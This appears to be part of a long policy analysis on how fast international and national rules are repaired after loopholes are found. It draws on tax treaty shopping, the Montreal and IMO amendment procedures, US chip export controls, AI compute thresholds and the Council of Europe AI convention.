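The table understates how long the fast procedures take because its months are counted from the decision. For Novichok, 21 of the 27 months between the attack and the legal effect came before the decision. These procedures reliably shorten only the time after governments agree. The Montreal adjustments and the Novichok entries also each took effect for all parties at once, so there was no further wait for wide coverage.

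These procedures can bind governments without a new ratification because governments consented to them when they joined the treaty. A legislature that ratified the Montreal Protocol also accepted later adjustments it had not seen. Legislatures are unlikely to give up a vote on later changes unless the treaty limits what the procedure can change. Montreal adjustments apply only to gases the protocol already controls, which is why adding HFCs took an amendment. Tacit acceptance under SOLAS covers most of the technical annexes but not the convention's articles.

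Few governments stood to lose much, which also helped. There is almost no lawful business in nerve agents, and the 2018 adjustment gave companies more freedom. By contrast, a country that profits from conduit companies would probably object if an amendment to close a tax loophole went through tacit acceptance, and the amendment would then not bind the member whose participation mattered most.

### Whether only easy changes go through

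The fast procedures may be fast only because governments reserve them for uncontroversial changes, which would have passed quickly anyway. The comparison between the Basel lists and the Basel ban is open to this objection.

The SOLAS amendments are the best evidence that the new procedure itself made amendment faster. They dealt with technical safety rules both before and after the procedure changed in 1974, and the IMO was responsible for them throughout. Six sets of amendments failed under the old procedure, while later ones generally took less than two years. Some of the later amendments may have been easier, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Even easy changes evidently get stuck if each government has to act.

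The parties to the Montreal Protocol also used an adjustment to make a hard change in September 2007, when they sped up the phase-out of HCFCs. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6*, developed countries had to cut production and consumption by 75% by 2010 and 90% by 2015. Developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2013 and cut them by 67.5% by 2025. The change affected whole industries, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that delegates called the deal "historic". EFCTC, an industry group, expected it to be in force before June 2008, within nine months of the meeting.

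Developing countries accepted the faster schedule because, under the same decision, the protocol's fund would cover all of their agreed extra costs. The procedure made the change binding quickly, but the funding had already reduced the number of countries that stood to lose from it. Russia also received something in return for accepting the Novichok entries, though less.

The IMO recently tried to use tacit acceptance for a costly change without such a settlement. In April 2025 its members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which combines a fuel standard with a charge on greenhouse gas emissions. They were due to adopt it that October, but 57 states voted to postpone the decision for a year and 49 voted to go ahead, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) names the United States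 and Saudi Arabia as leaders of the opposition.

The opponents challenged the procedure as well as the charge. Ammonia Energy Association's *IMO* describes a push in October 2025 to replace tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance by each state, a return to the method that failed before 1974. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that a year later several delegations argued that mandatory payments do not belong in the relevant treaty annex. If they are right, this change cannot use that annex's fast procedure.

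The members met in the week ending 4 December 2026 and again did not vote, although most countries backed the core design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). They agreed on the outline of a new text, which Carbon Brief judges weaker. The new text would at first replace two levels of emission targets with one, and let companies invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into a common fund. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that negotiations continue in April 2027 and that the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned. They would then take effect nearly four years after members approved the first draft.

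The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that members still have to cooperate on guidelines and checks afterwards. He has a point, since governments enforce IMO rules on their own ships.

Tacit acceptance saves the years that governments would spend ratifying an amendment, but it doesn't help them agree on one, and it may make agreement harder. In 1995, a government that disliked the Basel ban could let it pass and then not ratify it, as several large economies did. Under tacit acceptance, a government that does not object after the vote is bound, so an opponent has a strong reason to fight the amendment before it is adopted.

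## Estimating the time from discovery to closure

Few international repairs have a date for every stage of patch time, but two do. Adding Novichok agents to the chemical weapons schedules took 27 months from the Salisbury attack, and repairing treaty shopping took nearly 59 years. Most future repairs will probably fall between these two, so a useful estimate needs a third path that combines several cases.

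### A fast, a typical and a slow path

| Stage | Fast: Novichok list | Typical: a popular fix that needs ratification | Slow: treaty shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use to official notice | almost none | 1 year | 13 years |
| Notice to political mandate | 7½ months | 1 year | 36 years |
| Mandate to agreed text | 13½ months | 2 years | 2¼ years |
| Text to first legal effect | 6 months | 2 years | 3¼ years |
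| First effect to wide coverage | none | 2 years | 4 years |
| Total | 27 months | 8 years | about 59 years |

In the fast column, the mandate is the formal proposal that started the amendment procedure. The typical column is for a fix that most governments want but that each of them has to ratify. Its figures are rounded and come from these cases:

- **Notice.** One year is a guess. Disclosure rules can cut this stage to zero, but many countries have none. Michel reports that very few countries acted on the OECD's 2015 recommendations on disclosure, which were only "best practices", until the EU adopted DAC6.
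- **Mandate.** The G20 leaders first mentioned profit shifting 13 months before their finance ministers endorsed a plan.
- **Text.** The BEPS negotiations took two years and two and a half months.
- **First effect.** The multilateral instrument (MLI) first changed payments 25 months after governments adopted its text. The Kigali Amendment took 26 months.
- **Wide coverage.** About half of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified Kigali a year and a half after it took effect, but China and India took more than two years. The MLI needed three years to cover half the pairs among its first-day signatories.

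The last figure in the slow column is an estimate. In May 2022, at most 41% of the treaties between Inclusive Framework members met the standard on treaty abuse. Agence Europe's *OECD members are making progress in combating tax treaty abuse* puts the number at around 1,360 for 2023, which is about 57% if the total was still near 2,400. New terms on withholding taxes start on 1 January, so the share probably passed one half on 1 January 2023, four years after the first changes.

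A reasonable range for a fix that has political support but needs ratification is about 6 to 11½ years. The low end assumes that the loophole is noticed immediately, that a mandate comes as quickly as in the Novichok case, and that coverage grows as quickly as the Kigali Amendment gained parties. The high end uses the durations of the last three stages in the treaty-shopping case. There is no useful upper limit for a loophole that an important government wants to keep.

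The date of the mandate has the largest effect on the total. Treaty shopping had been going on for 49 years when the finance ministers endorsed the plan in July 2013. Counting from that date gives 9½ years, which is within the range for a typical repair, instead of 59.

The choice of end date matters less, but it can still change the result by several years. The last stage took three years if we count pairs of first-day signatories, and up to about seven if we count all tax treaties worldwide. The longer figure is based on the OECD's *Montenegro signs the multilateral BEPS Convention* (2025), which reports that the MLI had changed roughly half of those treaties (over 1,600 of more than 3,000) by November 2025. A count weighted by money would be the best measure, but nobody has published one.

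### What AI could shorten

AI can help most with work that one government can do alone. It could search reported transactions for odd patterns, or the rules themselves for gaps that no one has yet reported using. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loopholes their model found could serve as an audit signal, because each one points to a rule that needs repair. AI could also draft alternative clauses and check a proposed clause against hundreds of treaties and national laws, which would otherwise take a team of lawyers months.

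AI can do much less to speed up consent, whether in negotiation or ratification. Faster drafting would not have ended the BEPS negotiators' wait for the new American limitation on benefits article. The OECD's *Signatories and Parties to the Multilateral Convention* (2025) shows that half of the first-day signatories had the MLI in force by April 2020, 34 months after signing. The treaty's own waiting period accounts for only three or four of those months. Governments and legislatures used the rest, partly on paperwork that AI could speed up, such as lists of treaties, translations and draft laws.

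The next table applies fairly generous assumptions to the typical path.

| Stage | Now | With AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use to official notice | 1 year | 0 | Nothing, if the authority has the data |
| Notice to political mandate | 1 year | 1 year | Getting ministers to care |
| Mandate to agreed text | 2 years | 1 year | Bargaining |
| Text to first legal effect | 2 years | 1½ years | Votes and fixed waiting periods |
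| First effect to wide coverage | 2 years | 1½ years | Slower governments |
| Total | 8 years | 5 years | |

AI removes three years from an eight-year process, leaving five, so the speed-up is 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6. Better models would not raise this figure, because the three years are already gone. If AI only made that work ten times faster, it would take 0.3 years, the total would be 5.3 years, and the speed-up would be 1.5. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole can become.

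Changing the procedure would save more time. If the members of a treaty had agreed in advance that decisions bind all of them after six months, as with the chemical weapons schedules, the last two stages would take half a year instead of four years. The typical path would then take 4½ years without AI, which is 1.8 times as fast, and 2½ years with AI, which is 3.2 times as fast. This assumes that governments would agree on the text just as quickly if they could not opt out afterwards, but the shipping negotiations at the IMO suggest that they often would not.

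AI would have made less difference to treaty shopping. Even if it had eliminated the 13 years before official notice and produced the same savings in the later stages, the repair would have taken about 44 years.

Even a modest speed-up can save governments a lot of money. The OECD cites estimates from 2017 that profit shifting costs them $100 billion to $240 billion a year. Treaty shopping is only one part of this, and the new rules seem to have stopped only some of it. But if the fix prevented even 1% of the total loss, adopting it three years earlier would have saved $3 billion to $7 billion.

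### How many loopholes are open at once

A government may care more about how many loopholes people can use at any given time than about how long one repair takes. Little's law connects the two. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives the law as L = λW, where L is the average number of open loopholes, λ is the number found per year, and W is the average number of years each one stays open.

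Suppose that people find three loopholes over ten years. The loopholes stay open for two, five and eight years, and governments close all three before the ten years are up. That makes 15 loophole-years in total.

1. Divide the 15 by the ten years. On average, 1.5 loopholes were open at a time (L).
2. Divide the 15 by the three loopholes. On average, each stayed open for five years (W).
3. People found three in ten years, or 0.3 a year (λ), and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5.

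Both averages use the same 15 loophole-years, so they are always consistent, whether governments close the oldest or the newest loopholes first. The law is exact for the past, but Little points out that this is measurement, not forecasting. A forecast also needs a steady state, in which the rate of discovery and the average closing time stay roughly the same.

Suppose people find four cross-border loopholes a year and governments take six years to close each one, near the low end of the range for a ratified fix. In a steady state, 4 × 6 = 24 loopholes are open at any time. If AI then raises the number found to 40 a year and cuts the closing time to five years, the steady-state number rises to 40 × 5 = 200, even though each repair is faster.

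Governments would still be closing about four old loopholes a year while 40 new ones appeared, so the number open would grow by 36 a year. It would reach 60 after one year and about 200 after five.

To keep the number of open loopholes at 24 with 40 discoveries a year, governments would have to close each loophole in 0.6 years, or just over seven months. The Novichok repair took almost four times as long, even though nearly every government supported it. No plausible speed-up of treaty repair can therefore offset a tenfold rise in discoveries. Governments would also have to close many loopholes with each repair, or write treaties with fewer loopholes.

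An average time to closure can obscure the loopholes that matter most. The law also holds for separate classes of loopholes. Suppose governments take five years to close each of 36 of the 40 loopholes discovered every year, but the other four have defenders who keep them open for 59 years, as conduit countries did with treaty shopping. In a steady state, 36 × 5 = 180 ordinary loopholes and 4 × 59 = 236 protected ones would be open. The protected loopholes would be only a tenth of those discovered but more than half of those open, though they would take decades to accumulate.

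### When the formula misleads

The calculation treats every loophole as a separate repair, but a general standard such as the principal purpose test can deal with many at once. If tax authorities could use such a standard to stop 30 of each year's 40 new loopholes within a year, and the other ten still took five years, the number open would be 30 × 1 + 10 × 5 = 80 instead of 200. The law still holds, but the old closing time can't be used to predict the new one. Specific legislation can also deal with several loopholes at once. Each British measure against disclosed schemes seems to have dealt with nine or ten of them.

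One year may be too optimistic an estimate of how long a standard takes to work, since the Danish conduit cases took about 17 years to get through the courts. But a company that expects to lose may give up its scheme long before a judgment, so the time to a final ruling overstates the delay.

Governments may also be unable to keep up. If negotiators and legislatures can deal with only ten loopholes a year and people find 40, the backlog grows by 30 a year. *Some Important Relationships in Queueing Theory* derives the formula assuming that the long-run averages exist, but they don't if the backlog keeps growing. Loopholes would also take longer to close as the backlog grew, so an estimate based on the years before AI would be too low.

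The number of discoveries is uncertain too. Many late exploits in SocioHack were old mechanisms in new wording, and 40 such discoveries might need only a handful of repairs. A faster search might also use up the easy loopholes in a fixed set of treaties, and the rate of discovery would then fall. I would not count on the lower rate lasting, because governments keep adding treaties and patches, which create new combinations to search.

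### Whether AI favours rule-makers or avoiders

Security researchers face a similar question, because a tool that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as an open question how to steer the balance between these two uses towards safety. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines the balance by how much each side has to invest to win. For tax rules, that means comparing what governments must spend to keep a rule working with what companies must spend to get around it.

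Governments have a big advantage before they publish a text. They can search a draft for loopholes in private and correct it within days, because no company relies on it yet and no legislature has voted on it. The same correction may take eight years once the treaty is in force. Governments also write the procedure, so they can require companies to report schemes, choose a general standard over a list of conditions, or backdate a correction, as they did with the minimum tax. Some of them can probably get better AI models than most companies, and they can compare the tax returns of thousands of taxpayers.

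Companies can act faster than governments. The group in *Aiken* set up its route in two days, and a company can adopt a new AI system without a public tender or a vote. It also knows its own contracts, accounts and plans, while the tax authority sees only what the company reports.

A company needs only one gap that works. Suppose a draft has 20 gaps, and the negotiators' search has a 90% chance of finding each one. On average two survive, and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the search has a 99% chance of finding each gap, that falls to 18%. The calculation assumes that the chances are independent, which is too pessimistic if both sides use similar models, because a government would then tend to find the same gaps as the companies. A surviving gap may also help only a few companies, or a court may reject its use.

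But negotiators can test a draft only with the models they have, while companies can search the final text with every later model. If governments tested a treaty in 2026, companies could search it with the models of 2034 before a typical repair covered most of the activity. Governments can also search again with each new model, but any loopholes they find then have to go through the slow repair process.

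All of these advantages depend on governments using AI. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that an attacker who invests something will beat a defender who invests nothing. This is a danger for countries with weak tax administrations, which already struggle to apply existing rules.

AI probably favours rule-makers until they publish a text and avoiders afterwards, at least where repairs need ratification. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking how to move the balance towards defence is more useful than asking which side is ahead. For treaties, the easiest way to move it is to search much harder for loopholes before signing.

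### How far to trust the estimate

Nearly all the evidence comes from tax, and tax treaties are unusual. Most are bilateral, so a repair needs both partners to adopt it, and coverage grows more slowly than membership. Under the MLI, it took 15 months longer to cover half of the pairs of first-day signatories than to cover half of the signatories. A single treaty that binds each country separately would have avoided that delay. But the OECD already had specialist staff, regular meetings and much of the wording, which a newer field of regulation would lack.

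The cases also include only loopholes that somebody noticed and governments eventually repaired. Suppose that governments close five of ten loopholes after eight years each, and that the other five are still open after 20. The average for the repaired loopholes is eight years, but the average for all ten is at least 14. Some quick repairs may also be missing, because officials can settle a small problem in a letter they never publish. Omitting unnoticed and unrepaired loopholes probably biases the estimate more than omitting quick repairs, since a loophole that nobody has reported can stay open indefinitely.

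The most serious objection is that much of the delay came from governments' interests rather than their procedures. India defended the Mauritius route for years, the Antilles earned a large part of their revenue from conduits, and no government had promised to act on treaty shopping before 2013. The 36 years before the mandate are therefore weak evidence of how fast governments can move when they want to.

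The years after the mandate are better evidence, though interests affected them too. The United Kingdom signed the MLI in June 2017 and ratified it a year later, and the new terms began to apply to British withholding taxes on 1 January 2019, according to the government's notice *Multilateral convention to implement tax treaty related measures*. That was 19 months after signature, compared with nine years and seven months for the treaty between Spain and Argentina. If every government had moved as fast as the British one, the new terms would have covered most of the treaties in the MLI 5½ years after the mandate instead of 9½. Slower governments, whether reluctant or just busy, added about four years, so 5½ years is a fair estimate of how long this procedure takes when everyone cooperates.

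Interests can also change again after a repair. International Tax Review's *A Decade of BEPS* cites competition for investment and the position of the United States, and argues that keeping governments in agreement can be as hard as getting them to agree.

AI might shorten the wait for a mandate, which the estimate leaves unchanged. Newspaper reports about well-known companies helped start the BEPS project, and a sudden wave of AI-designed schemes could cause a similar outcry. But hundreds of small, obscure schemes might cost just as much without making the news.

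## How rules on AI have been bypassed and revised so far

Governments had decades of experience with tax treaties before the BEPS project. Rules on AI are only a few years old, but some have already been avoided and repaired several times. The longest record comes from American export controls on chips. The US government can revise these rules without any other country's ratification, so they show how much delay remains when ratification isn't needed.

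### Chips redesigned to fit the limits

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced that exporters would need a licence to send the most powerful chips to China. The rule applied to a chip only if it reached two limits at once:

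- **Computing performance.** BIS multiplied the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992.
- **Connection speed.** The limit for exchanging data with other chips was 600 gigabytes a second, which the A100 just reached.

A month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800. It computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no licence. Nvidia had been able to prepare since late August, when the US government told it that exports of the A100 would need a licence.

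BIS announced a revision on 17 October 2023, about 11 months after the A800 became public. The revision dropped the limit on connection speed, so a slower connection no longer exempted a chip. It also added a limit on performance per unit of chip area, because customers could otherwise have reached the same total performance with more small chips.

By November 2023 the press was reporting on Nvidia's next design for China, the H20. It computed much more slowly than the banned chips but had very fast memory, which matters more for running a finished model than for training one. In December the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the limits, she would control its export the very next day. The government acted on the H20 16 months later, under a new administration. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the chip needed an export licence, along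 with any other chip that matched its memory or connection speed.

Each revision dealt with the features of the previous chip, much like the narrow patches in the SocioHack simulation. Drafting and procedure account for little of the delay. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) explains that the American export control statute exempts these rules from the usual notice, public comment and waiting period. The bureau filed the extension on a Thursday, and it took effect the following Monday. Most of the 11 and 17 months must therefore have been spent noticing the new chips, judging how much they mattered and deciding to act.

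The US government may also have been unsure whether it wanted to stop H20 exports. In July 2025, three months after imposing the licence requirement, it assured Nvidia that it would grant licences. As with India and the Mauritius route, a long delay is weak evidence that the procedure is slow if officials were content to leave the gap open.

### Renting chips in another country

Export controls apply to a chip when somebody ships or transfers it, but a company in China that rents time on chips in a third country receives only the results of the computation. BIS had noticed this by October 2023, when it asked for public comments on how to deal with rented computing.

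The first broad US attempt at a repair failed. In January 2025 the outgoing administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The next administration never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it, but the text stayed in the regulations until November 2026. Measuring repair time by publication dates would therefore wrongly count those 22 months as a period of protection.

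The replacement came into force on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives its purpose as preventing people from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the American government's new official term for AI.) The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), works like this for a data centre in Malaysia:

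1. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips there, because BIS considers the risk of diversion too high in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.
2. In any country, the exporter also needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will supply a significant volume of computing to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or in Macau.
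3. If the data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator needs the licence.
4. A data centre that already had such customers has 90 days to get one, until 17 February 2027.

The licence requirement also covers a parent company's foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese group cannot avoid it by renting computing through a subsidiary in Singapore, because data centres have to check who owns or controls their customers. This prevents the kind of workaround that conduit companies provide in tax. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Enforcing that exemption requires finding out what a customer does with the computing, which is harder than reading a chip's specifications.

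The rule closes a loophole and also helps officials enforce an existing ban. Renting computing power abroad was lawful, so stopping it required new wording. Diversion, in which somebody ships a chip on to a forbidden buyer, was already a breach, and the new licence requirement for five countries mainly gives officials an earlier chance to catch it. Chip factories must also presume that a design from an unapproved company is restricted, and according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule narrows the ways they can show otherwise. Legislators could use the same kind of presumption against other loopholes, but it creates more paperwork for honest customers.

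The government issued the rule 37 months after requesting comments. That is longer than governments took to negotiate the BEPS rules, even though this government was acting alone and had known about the problem throughout.

### Companies owned by listed companies

The United States also keeps lists of foreign companies that cannot receive certain goods without a licence. Exporters could still supply an unlisted company that a listed one owned. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. A company with a 49% listed owner still falls outside the rule's ownership limit, so BIS told exporters to treat a significant minority stake as a warning sign. The ownership test in a tax treaty's limitation on benefits article has a similar weakness, which the principal purpose test helps to cover.

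The Affiliates Rule applied for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025. BIS has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the trade truce between the United States and China. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China also extended the suspension of its own controls on 16 American companies and organisations by two months, citing the latest round of trade talks.

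Both governments can therefore restore their controls in January without drafting anything. The gap is open because the American government traded the fix for something it wanted more. A ratified treaty change is harder to trade away. For example, if a country leaves the multilateral instrument, the changes to its tax treaties remain.

| Gap | Publicly known by | Revision | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
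| Chips with slower connections | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 |
| Slower chips with fast memory | November 2023 | April 2025 | 17 |
| Rented computing abroad | October 2023 | November 2026 | 37 |
| Unlisted companies with listed owners | Uncertain | September 2025, then suspended | Still open |

As of early December 2026, exporters still need a licence to send advanced chips to companies based in China. The rule on remote access is about two weeks old, so nobody can yet say whether it works. It may change again, because BIS is taking comments on it until mid-January.

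### What a compute threshold measures

Other rules on AI apply to the models themselves. Legislators wanted to regulate the most capable models without burdening small developers, and they needed a test that a company could apply before finishing a model. They chose the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic.

A common rule of thumb estimates the total as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model that take part in each calculation and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion such values on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, not counting any later training.

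A general-purpose model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. Its developer would then have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The same model would be far below the threshold in California's SB 53, a 2025 law that applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's count includes later stages of training, such as fine-tuning.

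The two laws also differ in who can move the line.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Who can change it | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | The state legislature, by a new law |
| Time for objections | Three months, extendable by another three | None, but the bill has to pass both houses |
| Regular review | The Commission must keep the threshold up to date | A state department makes yearly recommendations from 2027 |
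| Models below the line | The Commission can designate one as equally capable | Outside the definition |

The European procedure resembles tacit acceptance in shipping, since a change goes through if nobody objects in time. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which backs up the precise rule with a general standard. California has neither mechanism, although its legislature can act within one session. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will matter for AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

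### A line that moves without being crossed

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Outside estimates had typically been too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish credits much of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, not just more computation.

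Under SB 53, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic did not need to redesign anything to stay below this threshold. It had a commercial reason to train efficiently regardless of the law. The rule missed part of what it was meant to cover, even though nobody exploited a loophole.

The word "most" allows exceptions. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. He also guesses that the first Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods are three times as efficient, in which case a model of the same strength would still take 10²⁶ today. On these numbers, California's threshold would still cover the strongest models, but with almost no margin.

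The faster training becomes more efficient, the sooner a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. If the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor g each year, a capability that once took C operations takes C ÷ gᵗ after t years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a several-fold annual fall, possibly tenfold or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of g of about 3 for 2012 to 2023, and calculates 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025 that were catching up with the frontier.

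| Yearly fall in computation for the same capability | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 10 times | 12 months |
| 16 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

The last two rows probably overstate how fast the frontier moves, because developers who are catching up can copy what worked for others. But even the slowest estimate is fast by legal standards. An American executive order had already used the figure of 10²⁶ in October 2023. If the computation required falls by a factor of three a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations then would take about 3 × 10²⁴ now, which is also below the European threshold. If a new threshold had to wait eight years for ratification, like the typical treaty repair, the requirement would fall more than 6,000-fold in that time.

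A fixed threshold can also become too broad. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to train models above it, including some whose models are by then quite ordinary. Whether that matters depends on the rule's purpose. A legislature worried about a particular capability, such as help with weapons, needs a threshold that falls over time. If it wants to watch only the few leading developers, it may have to raise the threshold.

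### Lowering the line

Anthropic called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, as IT之家 also reports. Since June 2026 it has proposed a lower threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish said relying on the higher figure alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes its training is more efficient.

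David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the lower threshold on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that it could burden smaller developers and favour richer laboratories. The article also puts 10²⁵ at about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure cast doubt on that comparison, as most of its 2026 models were within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold or below it. Sacks's concern about smaller developers is reasonable, but Anthropic's proposal partly addresses it by covering only large developers.

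The disclosure also shows how hard it is for a government to notice that a threshold is out of date. With a tax scheme, officials can count payments, and sometimes an adviser has to report the scheme. Here the evidence was a number that laboratories keep secret for competitive reasons, and outsiders had guessed it wrong. Legislators learned about the problem because one company chose to publish, but a developer that preferred lighter regulation could have said nothing.

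Tax law has few close parallels, because a 30% rate means the same thing when technology improves. The nearest earlier case is probably the Montreal Protocol, whose fast procedure could tighten existing limits but not add HFCs. A procedure that can only lower a compute threshold would have the same weakness if computation stopped being a useful measure. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses one alternative, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But it leaves out the second stage, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

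### Two models withdrawn overnight

The fastest intervention so far came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not filter users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everybody, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026). In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department, describes the controls as unprecedented.

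The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. A treaty body would barely have circulated a proposal in that time. But the letter, which was aimed at foreigners, also cut off every American user because nobody had checked beforehand whether the company could carry it out as written. Months of comments in a treaty negotiation would probably have exposed that problem.

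Cody attributes the reversal to comparable models being available elsewhere, which made the restriction hard to sustain. That may be part of the reason, but Anthropic also agreed to additional safeguards, so the government may simply have got what it wanted. The episode does not show how long a restriction on one company would have lasted if the company had refused.

The letter was separate from an executive order on advanced AI that the president had signed earlier that month. Under the order's voluntary framework, developers give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Conner regards the result as licensing in practice. The Brennan Center (2026) thought the "chaotic" ban might preview how the administration would regulate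 AI.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finalised the framework in early August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore do not know which models it covers, or whether a developer may also share a model with other governments. Secrecy makes it harder to search a rule for loopholes, but it also prevents independent researchers from finding them before others exploit them, and other countries from aligning their own rules with it.

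### How far one government's revision reaches

These changes were faster than the treaty repairs. BIS took 11 to 37 months to close the gaps in its chip rules, and the letter to Anthropic worked within a day, while a typical treaty repair that needs ratification takes about eight years. The difference comes mostly from the last two stages. An American export rule can apply to everyone it covers on the day it is published, but the multilateral instrument took years to spread from one pair of countries to the next.

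American export controls bind only those whom the United States can reach. The controls of October 2022 also covered chipmaking machines, some of which come from Japan and the Netherlands. American officials could not stop Japanese or Dutch companies from selling machines that contained no American technology, so they had to persuade the two governments to adopt controls of their own. Japan's took effect in July 2023 and the Netherlands' in September, nine and eleven months after the American ones. This was about the easiest case possible, because both countries are close allies with few machine makers to regulate.

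The United States has more leverage with chips, because data centres all over the world want American designs and the licence requirement applies wherever the chip goes. It uses this leverage openly in the November 2026 rule, under which countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements. Like ending a tax treaty, this approach works best for a government with a market that others cannot easily replace. American leverage would weaken if buyers found good chips elsewhere, and most governments have nothing comparable to withhold.

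No such leverage connects the European and Californian compute thresholds. If the Commission changed the European figure next year, California's would stay at 10²⁶ until the state legislature voted to change it. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk under EU rules but is not a frontier model under California's. Even if both jurisdictions act quickly, they can create a new mismatch whenever one of them changes its rule separately.

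## Writing an international AI agreement that can be repaired in time

The United States could revise its chip rules alone, but a limit on AI training that holds in several countries needs an international agreement. How fast governments can repair that agreement depends largely on the clauses they put in it before anyone finds a loophole.

### What exists in December 2026

The first binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The Council of Europe (2024) opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024. It enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three member states. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU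 had ratified. If four more ratify before the end of December, including at least three member states, the convention will enter into force on 1 April 2027. By comparison, the multilateral instrument (MLI) for tax treaties had its fifth ratification nine and a half months after its signing ceremony.

The convention sets out principles such as transparency and accountability, and leaves each country to choose its own measures. It has no compute threshold, and it defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. It would be hard to design an AI system that falls just outside that definition.

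The convention exempts national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer that keeps its most capable model in-house might argue that the research exemption applies.

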